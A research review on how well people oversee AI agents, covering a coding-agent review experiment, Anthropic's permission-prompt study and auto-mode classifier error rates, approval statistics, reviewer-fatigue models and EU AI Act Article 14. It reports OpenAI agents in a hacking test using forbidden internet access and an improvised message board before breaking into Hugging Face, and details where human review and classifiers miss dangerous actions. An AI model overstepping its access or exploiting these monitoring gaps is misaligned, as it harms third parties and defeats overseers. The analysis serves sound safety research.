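*Looks Fine to Me* combines the experiment on 36 people overseeing a coding agent with earlier interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees said they checked more when the stakes seemed higher and less when they were in a hurry. One stopped examining the AI's work once it seemed to be doing a good job, and another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some cut back on checking deliberately, while others realized only afterwards that they had done so, such as one who found that an article the AI had cited did not exist. These self-reports leave out any lapses the interviewees never noticed.

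In the experiment, the agent wrote six short Python functions for each participant. Two were correct, two contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and two contained a silent defect, an error that the check did not detect. Participants could hand in a function only if it passed the check, but the researchers had told them the check covered only basic functionality. They could also read the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

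Participants failed to fix 43 (61%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In four of those 43 cases, they noticed the defect but did not repair it properly. In 34 of the 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
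|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without following this path. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The five people who produced revealing evidence without recognising it had a different problem, since the wrong answer was already on their screen.

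The rarity of errors cannot explain these misses, because four of every six functions contained one. Time on task is also an unlikely explanation, because participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. They had seen the results of their first three solutions before the second round, so feedback and practice may both have helped. With only six tasks each, they did not work long enough to show what happens over a day of reviewing code.

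The passing check is a better candidate, because people relied on it as they might rely on an alarm staying silent. One participant said he assumed the solution was correct once the check and his test cases had passed. This resembles automation complacency, except that the researchers had warned everyone that the check was incomplete.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable relationship with success, so people who delegate a lot of work to agents do not seem to become better at checking it.

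A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a function that had failed its check, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a correct function came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the effect still needs to be confirmed.

The 61% also depends on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but this does not show that slower review would have caught more, because repairing a defect also takes time.

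### One dangerous command in each session

Reviewers can return to code saved in a file, but a permission prompt requires an immediate decision about an action. In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people make such decisions and examined the effect of earlier prompts.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

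The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, whose classifier decides on actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. These figures are enough to complete the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
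|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, catching 15% of those it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A person who reviewed only the few commands a classifier flagged as doubtful might do better, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

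Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

### Does the 17% to 5% fall show a decline?

Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the fall is a difference between people who encountered it early and other people who encountered it late. It would show that individuals got worse only if the two groups were otherwise alike, which is likely if the vendor placed the command at random. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor did. If the vendor replaced a prompt after a fixed time, for example, the testers with 50 or more earlier prompts would include more of those who clicked through prompts quickly.

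Differences between testers could produce the whole fall without anyone's attention changing. Suppose careful testers always block 30% of dangerous commands and hasty testers always block 3%. A group in which half the testers are careful would block about 17%, and a group in which only 7% are careful would block about 5%. Such a large difference between the groups is unlikely, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though a smaller difference could explain part of it.

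Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group either, but the overall block rate of 13.6% sets a limit. If testers with an intermediate number of prompts blocked between 5% and 17% of commands, at most about 300 of the 1,053 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts.

Random placement would still leave the cause uncertain, because a tester at the fifty-first prompt has both worked longer and seen more harmless prompts than one at the tenth. The fall could be a vigilance decrement, approval fatigue, an effect of rarity or a mixture. A break before the late command would help separate them. Rest should restore performance if long work caused the fall, but it would not undo what a tester had learned about prompts being harmless.

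The decline also accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had blocked commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, which is 36 fewer misses out of 910. On these figures, shorter sessions would not have prevented most of the misses.

The test environment may partly explain why testers did so poorly even at the start. A command that would destroy a company's database does little harm in a practice project, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said he put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual, as Fraser's presence in the room did for the people watching his displays. It is unclear from this study which effect was larger.

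The testers' expectations probably mattered too. In the browser game from scalex.dev, about a third of the commands were threats, and players caught roughly two in three of those threats. The players knew they were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. The commands and the people also differed, so the gap between the two results does not measure the effect of expectation alone.

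Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. A month earlier, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to the software developer Simon Willison. Although Anthropic's interest is no reason to think that anyone miscounted, it makes the choice of commands important, because a classifier would do better on the kinds of danger its rules cover. Anthropic says only that the commands were clearly dangerous.

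The study also lacks a false alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d′ or criterion. But a clearly dangerous command should look suspicious to any programmer who reads it, so many of the testers who approved one probably either didn't read the prompt or didn't care what happened in a test environment.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic had published error rates for an earlier version of auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the decision.

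| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage alone would stop, but it avoids many false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about 93 dangerous actions and 8,490 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of stopped actions that are dangerous, would be about 1%. The two stages together would stop 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, which raises the PPV to 17%.

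When the classifier blocks an action needlessly, the user usually doesn't have to do anything, because the agent tries another approach. Sometimes the agent asks the user for permission instead, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. The user therefore gets far fewer prompts, but never sees a dangerous action that the classifier has allowed.

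The 17% comes from 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not asked it to overwrite the project's history by force.

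These 52 actions cannot show whether the classifier is better than a person, because they came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. People had already caught some of them, so a human catch rate calculated from this set would be inflated. The set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who carefully reviews every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The comparison of 89% with 13.6% is between software and people who were often not reviewing carefully, so it does not show how well an attentive engineer would do on the same commands.

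Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real work, which the tester study did not cover. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for delicate work, those sessions would have had more opportunities for serious harm. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic does not report how often people agreed with its grades.

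### Approval and rejection rates in daily use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably safe.

Neither figure is a miss rate, because nobody has determined which prompts and plans users should have refused. The override rates of hospital alerts have the same limitation. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, users who refuse 30 of the 1,000 may or may not have refused the dangerous one.

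The plan figure has the same gap. If 50 of 100 plans need changes and users reject 39, all with good reason, they have approved 11 of the 50 bad plans, a miss rate of 22%. If only 20 need changes, users who reject 39 may have missed none, but they have rejected at least 19 good plans. A user may also reject a safe and workable plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement.

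The contrast does show that Claude Code users do not approve everything they are asked to. One possible reason for the contrast is how much information each kind of request gives them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative kinds of approval request, and the single-line commands that make up most prompts as the least. Plans also come less often and before much work has been done, so rejecting one interrupts less. Plans may also be wrong more often. Anthropic's figures cannot separate these explanations. That would require an experiment that presents the same dangerous action both as part of a plan and as a single command.

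A prompt can also look familiar when the action it covers is new. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) contrasts phone apps, which ask for access to a particular resource such as the camera, with coding agents, which may ask to run commands they select as they work. A developer may reasonably get into the habit of approving a test script over twenty runs, then see the same prompt after the agent has rewritten the script.

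In March, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. If both figures cover comparable users and prompts, the share of prompts users refused fell from 7% to 3% by August. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have asked to do fewer unreasonable things. The change alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Approval rates also leave out actions that no longer produce a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule that lets shell commands run without asking. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. No human reviews the actions these settings allow, so there is no hit rate to measure for them.

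*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports about agents and files, of which 105 involved weaknesses in user review. In 80 of these 105 failures, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action, so at least six involved both problems. The counts do not measure the risk of either problem, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

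### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Staff at AI companies also review their own agents, often through security alerts. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking skills. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI lists earlier signs that its staff had seen:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
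|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no intervention |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after a software server failed, followed by evidence that an intruder had gained administrator control | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

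Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed these signs or failed to act on them. That fits May and June better than July, when staff did intervene. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know then that the agents had a message board, or did not understand its importance. The response dealt with the compromised server, but the larger problem went unrecognised.

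The staff who received the June alert investigated it, identified the test that had caused it and judged that the test could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so the staff may have taken the alert for what security analysts call a benign trigger.

OpenAI attributes the late detection partly to a gap in monitoring. Its software monitored agents' written reasoning mainly during internal coding work rather than research tests. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it made this estimate already knowing what the agents had done, and someone would still have had to stop the test after the alert.

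OpenAI's remedies also suggest that responsibility had been unclear. The company plans to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving agents and who may decide to pause the agents. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the test had continued because nobody judged it necessary to stop it.

OpenAI does not blame the missed warnings on workload or alert fatigue. As with the Target breach, testing that explanation would require a record of similar alerts the same staff had received. OpenAI is still reviewing its response processes. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The account of the May and June warnings therefore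 comes from OpenAI alone.

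## What the older miss and override rates predict for large streams of AI output

None of the direct tests followed people who screen thousands of AI outputs a day, so a forecast for that work has to use rates from other tasks. To see how much the forecast depends on which rates are used, suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day and 10 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. That is about as rare as breast cancer in Australia, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence at 115 per 100,000.

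### Reading every output

At two minutes each, reading all 10,000 outputs takes 333 hours a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer reads about 240 outputs a day and comes across a harmful one roughly every four working days. The table shows how many harmful outputs reviewers would miss at the miss rates from earlier studies.

| Source of the miss rate | Prevalence in the source | Miss rate | Harmful outputs that pass each day |
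|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in overlapping photographs (Wolfe and colleagues) | 1% | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Agent commands in a browser game (scalex.dev) | About 34% | About 34% | 3 of 10 |
| Rarest items in a baggage game (Mitroff and Biggs) | Below 0.15% each | 73% | 7 of 10 |
| Commands planted among permission prompts (Anthropic) | One per session | 86% | 9 of 10 |

At these rates, reviewers would let through about 1,100 to 3,150 harmful outputs a year. Even at the lowest rate, they would catch all ten harmful outputs on only about 3% of days, if misses are independent.

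Prevalence alone does not explain the differences, since players of the browser game and laboratory observers looking for tools missed about the same share of targets, although prevalence was 34% in the game and 1% in the laboratory. The baggage game is the closest match in rarity. Mitroff and Biggs found that detection rose with the logarithm of a target's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. This matters because ten harmful outputs are unlikely to be ten examples of one problem. If they were split evenly among five kinds, each reviewer would see any given kind about once in 21 working days. But the five kinds might have more in common than scissors and dynamite do in an X-ray, which would make each kind easier to find than its frequency suggests.

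The planted commands are the material most similar to the AI outputs a reviewer would see. But the testers who missed them thought they were taking part in a coding study, while a person hired to screen outputs knows what the job is, so 86% is a pessimistic figure for dedicated reviewers. On the other hand, Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, and many harmful outputs are less obvious.

Time on task changes the forecast less than the choice of row does. The rows for the laboratory tools and the baggage game differ by more than four missed harmful outputs in ten. In one of the classic watch experiments, detections fell from about 85% to about 75%, and a similar fall here would let one more harmful output in ten pass late in a shift. The trial of English mammogram readers found no significant fall in detection. At the most pessimistic end of its confidence interval, the odds of detection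 fall by 11% over 100 cases, so a reviewer who started by missing 3.0 harmful outputs in ten would end up missing about 3.25.

### Adding a filter

A filter that catches 90% of harmful outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones would pass 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones to reviewers, so about 8% of the alerts would be true. One person could read all 109 in 3.6 hours, but no reviewer would see the tenth harmful output, because the filter would miss it.

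The older research supports two very different forecasts for this pile of alerts. A prevalence of 8% is fairly high for visual search. The observers in the tool search missed 7% of targets when prevalence was 50% and 30% when it was 1%, so a reviewer of this pile might miss a share between those two. Including the one that the filter missed, between 1.6 and 3.7 harmful outputs would pass each day.

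By the standards of alarm research, a system whose alarms are true 8% of the time is a very poor one. Most of the students whom Bliss and colleagues tested in 1995 responded to alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. A reviewer who did the same, and picked at random which 8% of the alerts to act on, would miss about eight of the nine true ones. More than nine harmful outputs would then pass each day. (This extends the pattern below the shares of true alarms that the experiment tested.)

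The better forecast depends mainly on whether the reviewer examines each alert. People in later alarm experiments ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them. A reviewer who gets the flagged text with each alert and has half a day to read 109 alerts can check every one, which favours the lower forecast. A developer who sees a single-line command while busy with something else is in a situation closer to that of the students.

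The filter saves about 330 hours of reading a day, but it does not necessarily make the stream safer. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful outputs they read, with or without the filter, reading everything would let 3.0 through and reading only the alerts would let 3.7 through. To make the filtered stream as safe as the unfiltered one, the miss rate on alerts would have to drop to about 22%. It may well drop that far because harmful outputs are more common among the alerts, as long as the false alerts do not lead the reviewer to stop reading.

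### Why an override rate does not determine a miss rate

Suppose the company's records show that the reviewer dismisses 90% of the alerts, or 98.1 of the 109 on an average day. That rate doesn't show how many harmful outputs the reviewer missed. If all the dismissed alerts were false, the reviewer dismissed 98.1% of the 100 false alerts and missed none of the harmful outputs that the filter had found. If they included all nine true alerts, the reviewer dismissed 89.1% of the false alerts and missed every harmful output that the filter had found.

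A short proof shows how far this uncertainty extends. Let v be the share of alerts that are true, O the override rate and m the share of true alerts that the reviewer dismisses. Dismissed true alerts then make up v·m of all alerts, and dismissed false ones make up the rest of the overrides, O − v·m. That second quantity cannot be less than zero or more than 1 − v, the share of alerts that are false. Rearranging gives the limits on the miss rate:

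max(0, [O − (1 − v)] / v) ≤ m ≤ min(1, O / v)

For this filter, v is 8.3%. The lower limit on the miss rate is zero unless the override rate exceeds 91.7%, and the upper limit is 100% if the override rate is at least 8.3%. An override rate between 8.3% and 91.7% is therefore compatible with any miss rate.

| Override rate | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
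| 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 39% | 100% |
| 98.9% | 87% | 100% |

The last row uses the override rate for allergy alerts at the Birmingham hospital. That rate looks bad here only because 8% of this filter's alerts are true. If only 1% were true, a reviewer could dismiss 98.9% of them without missing a true one. Most hospital studies report override rates below 91.7%, and in this stream, rates that low would not show whether the reviewer had missed anything.

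### The data that a forecast needs

One more number settles the matter. If A is the share of dismissals that were correct, the miss rate on true alerts is:

m = O(1 − A) / v

To find A, someone has to reread the dismissed alerts. In this example, a second person would need 3.3 hours to reread a day's 98 dismissals. If three of them turned out to be harmful, the reviewer would have missed three of the nine true alerts, or 33%.

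Rereading is a poor way to find the filter's own misses. The filter passes about 9,900 outputs a day, only one of them harmful, so an auditor would have to read for about 330 hours to expect to find it. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, avoids this search. If a reviewer's true miss rate is about 30%, roughly 80 planted errors are enough to measure it to within ten percentage points. Planting one a day among the 109 alerts takes 80 days. Planting ten a day takes eight days, but it raises the share of alerts that are harmful from 8% to 16%, which makes the reviewer's task easier than the one the company wants to measure.

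Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which any company can easily track. But over a session of 200 cases, the English mammogram readers cut their time per case by a quarter without measurably missing more cancers. Shorter reviews are a good reason to plant more errors, but review time is a poor substitute for measuring how many of those errors reviewers catch.

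All these calculations assume that people agree on which outputs are harmful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had AI models label 125 coding-agent actions while playing cautious, pragmatic and strict-compliance reviewers. The cautious persona labelled 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Overall agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Turan deliberately included many borderline actions, and people might disagree less than these personas did. Still, a miss rate is hard to interpret until the company has decided whose judgement defines a harmful output.

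### How the tasks compare

Even a carefully measured miss rate from another field applies to reviewing AI output only as far as the tasks are alike. The table compares the tasks feature by feature.

| Feature | In AI review | Likely effect on misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Slow at two minutes an item, faster if the queue grows | Fewer when slow, more when fast | Good in network monitoring, some in baggage screening |
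| Rarity | Harmful items often rarer than in experiments | More | Strong in visual search, thin for AI output |
| Memory load | Often needs a rule or an earlier step | More | Good for tones and lights, little for text |
| Self-pacing | Item usually stays until the reviewer decides | Fewer from lapses, more from stopping early | Mostly indirect |
| Feedback | Usually none | Unclear | Conflicting |
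| Variety of errors | Wide, with new kinds appearing | More | Good in visual search |
| Meaning rather than shape | Reviewer must work out what the item would do or imply | More when harmful items look ordinary | Suggestive, from one game |

The hypothetical reviewer reads one output every two minutes, far slower than the eight updates a minute at which people in *Cyber Vigilance* still detected 89% of matches. A manager who cut the reading time to 30 seconds would save 250 hours a day but lose some of the protection that the slower pace gives. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* said that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. In the browser game, misses rose towards the end of play, but players were also running out of time, so the game's author could not tell whether tiredness or haste was the cause.

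Training offers little protection against the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the effect in people who had just learned the job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

One finding points the other way. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares that effect with a different response to scarcity, in which people widen a category to include borderline cases as clear ones become rare. Standards such as "misleading" or "inappropriate" leave much more room for this than a search for a knife in a bag, so reviewers who judge text by them might block milder and milder outputs as the bad ones become rare. That would lower the miss rate and raise false alarms.

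**Memory load.** A reviewer who checks an agent's action may need to remember something from much earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of AI agents back to the first error. Half of these errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. In a run of 33 steps, that is about the sixth step, while the request that needs approval might come at the thirtieth. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The log therefore often contains the information a reviewer needs, but that information is not on the screen when they decide. An AI model did the tracing, and all the runs were failures, so the study does not show how often approvers face this problem in ordinary work.

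People can review a drafted reply at their own pace, as they can a mammogram. This lets them slow down over a hard item, but also skim one that looks easy. None of the direct tests compared people who reviewed AI output at their own pace with people who could not.

**Feedback.** Feedback prevented the decline on Mackworth's clock, but in some searches for rare targets it made people stricter about reporting one. How much feedback AI reviewers get depends on the field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that software can check much of what coding agents produce and that errors in code surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. A reviewer of AI-written contracts may never learn that they approved a clause they should have rejected.

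Practice on one kind of error may do little for the others. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for two rare letters, and the researchers inserted extra trials with known targets and feedback. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If a company plants only wrong refund amounts as test errors, its reviewers may not get better at spotting leaked addresses.

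The browser game offers the clearest comparison, because its players judged every kind of command at the same overall prevalence. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, and 52.5% of attacks hidden behind a familiar script name, even though the agent's log displayed the malicious contents just above the prompt. At those rates, reviewers of a stream with ten harmful outputs would miss about one if all ten were obvious and about five if all ten were hidden this way.

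Players also blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. That command starts with the same characters as the one that deletes everything, which suggests many players were reacting to how commands looked. Watchers could judge radar echoes and double jumps only by their appearance. Applying a miss rate from such a task to AI text assumes that harmful text also looks harmful.

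### The case for transfer and the case against

The best argument for applying the older findings to AI output is that some of them have held across different materials and people. People missed more targets when targets were rare, whether they were searching for tools, weapons, cancers or malicious emails, and this was true of students, new screeners and experienced radiologists. It would be surprising if machine-written text were an exception. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which a person has to notice a cue before they can act on it, and poor attention, motivation or training can each interfere.

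A large AI stream also has the conditions behind the older results in an extreme form: more items, a smaller share of harmful ones, and reviewers who learn less about their mistakes. One failure that Reid and colleagues expect in systems of many agents is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time. In the direct tests, people did not do noticeably better than the older work would suggest; most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

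The opposing case rests on the studies closest to real reading. Expert mammogram readers found about as many cancers late in a two-hour session as at the start, and in the simulated network task, where people interpreted numbers, performance barely changed over 12 minutes. Someone reviewing AI output can run the code, look up a source or ask the agent to explain itself, which neither group could do. Some of the misses in the direct tests also had little to do with vigilance, such as silent defects in code when participants never ran a test that would have revealed them.

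*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks and indirect measures, so researchers know little about how people oversee AI at work. People at work may save their effort for dangerous errors and let trivial ones through, in which case an average miss rate would overstate the damage.

These objections are good reasons not to assume that people reviewing AI outputs will get steadily worse within a session. They do much less to weaken the prediction that reviewers will miss more harmful outputs when such outputs are rare, because expertise did not protect radiologists from that effect. Reviewers also can't save their effort for the outputs that matter unless they can tell which ones those are, so a harmful output that looks routine will not get extra attention.

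People who screen a stream in which 0.1% of outputs are harmful will therefore probably miss a larger share of the harmful ones than they would in a test where half the items are harmful. Any estimate of the difference is a guess until someone measures it on that stream.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan simulated what happens to safety if reviewers get worse with every item they review. Each of the 125 agent actions had a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and an AI model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold therefore escalates more actions to the reviewer.

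With a reviewer who never errs, Turan's cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan had set the cost of letting through the worst actions at 50 times the cost of a needless escalation, and the risk scores did not separate dangerous actions from safe ones well enough to let many through. The simulation replaces this perfect reviewer with one whose reliability, r, depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

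r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, r_min, at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to 50% at the fiftieth and the minimum of 20% at the sixty-fifth.

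Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways. If the system escalates too little, they go ahead automatically. If it escalates too much, they reach a reviewer who is too tired to catch them. The total is lowest somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger that passes at the best rate | Danger that passes at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |

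Both percentages are high because the set was mostly hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous. Turan's claim is about the shape of the curve, in which more review eventually makes the system less safe.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. If the reviewer did not tire, sending them every action would be the safest policy. The curve also leaves out recovery. Under this curve, someone who rests for half an hour after 40 reviews is as tired at the forty-first as someone who worked straight through, whereas Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after such a rest.

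Existing data do not show which curve would be realistic. The fall from about 17% to about 5% among Anthropic's testers is proportionally nearly as steep as Turan's, but the two percentages come from different people. The mammogram readers showed no significant loss after 200 cases, which would put their capacity far above any value Turan tried.

If the assumed curve held for the invented stream, the number of alerts per person would matter a great deal. The next table shows the results of applying the curve with a capacity of 25, assuming that harmful outputs are spread evenly through the day and every reviewer starts the morning fresh.

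| Arrangement | Reviews per person | Harmful outputs that pass each day |
|---|---|---|
| Every output, 42 reviewers | About 240 | 6.5 of 10 |
| Filter, one reviewer | 109 | 5.3 of 10 |
| Filter, two reviewers | About 55 | 2.5 of 10 |
| Filter, four reviewers | About 27 | 1.0 of 10 |

With four reviewers, almost the only harmful output to get through is the one the filter missed. If the reviewers do not tire, like the mammogram readers, hiring three more would gain nothing. A company deciding whether to hire them therefore needs to know whether its reviewers tire.

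Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to real reviewers. The study would have to put the dangerous actions at random points in each session to avoid the ambiguity in Anthropic's data.

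## Rules and designs for human review of AI, 2024–2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems (Article 14), but it sets no limit on how many outputs one person may have to review. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and parts of regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent or a system that writes ordinary customer-service replies would probably not be.

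### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
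- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this additional check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule mainly prevents false identifications. If each checker independently confirms 10% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones, both will confirm 1% of false matches and 81% of true ones. In breast screening, by contrast, second readers found more cancers because one reader's concern could be enough for a recall.

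These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Garrigues.

### Workload, breaks and detection

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention queue length, shifts or breaks, and it does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An employer could give one person 240 outputs to review a day, or 2,400. Whether oversight is still "effective" at the higher number is a question for technical standards, regulators and courts.

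The awareness requirement addresses only part of the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The requirement also does not cover reviewers who distrust the AI but miss a harmful output because such outputs are rare or because they have been reading for three hours.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, while some of its causes lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen but does not decide how many cases an employee must clear in a day. Deployers have a separate duty, under Article 26, to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

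Enforcement is difficult too. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of awareness of it. (During the drafting, the European Parliament had warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases. The final recitals contain no such warning.)

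*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, makes the related criticism that a law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can tell when to do so. The article therefore calls for overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system when necessary. Planted errors would be one way to test this.

### Redesigning agents around the overseer

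Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's AI agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. They call this "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who approve one step after another lose track of what the agent is doing and get less practice at the work themselves, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capability.

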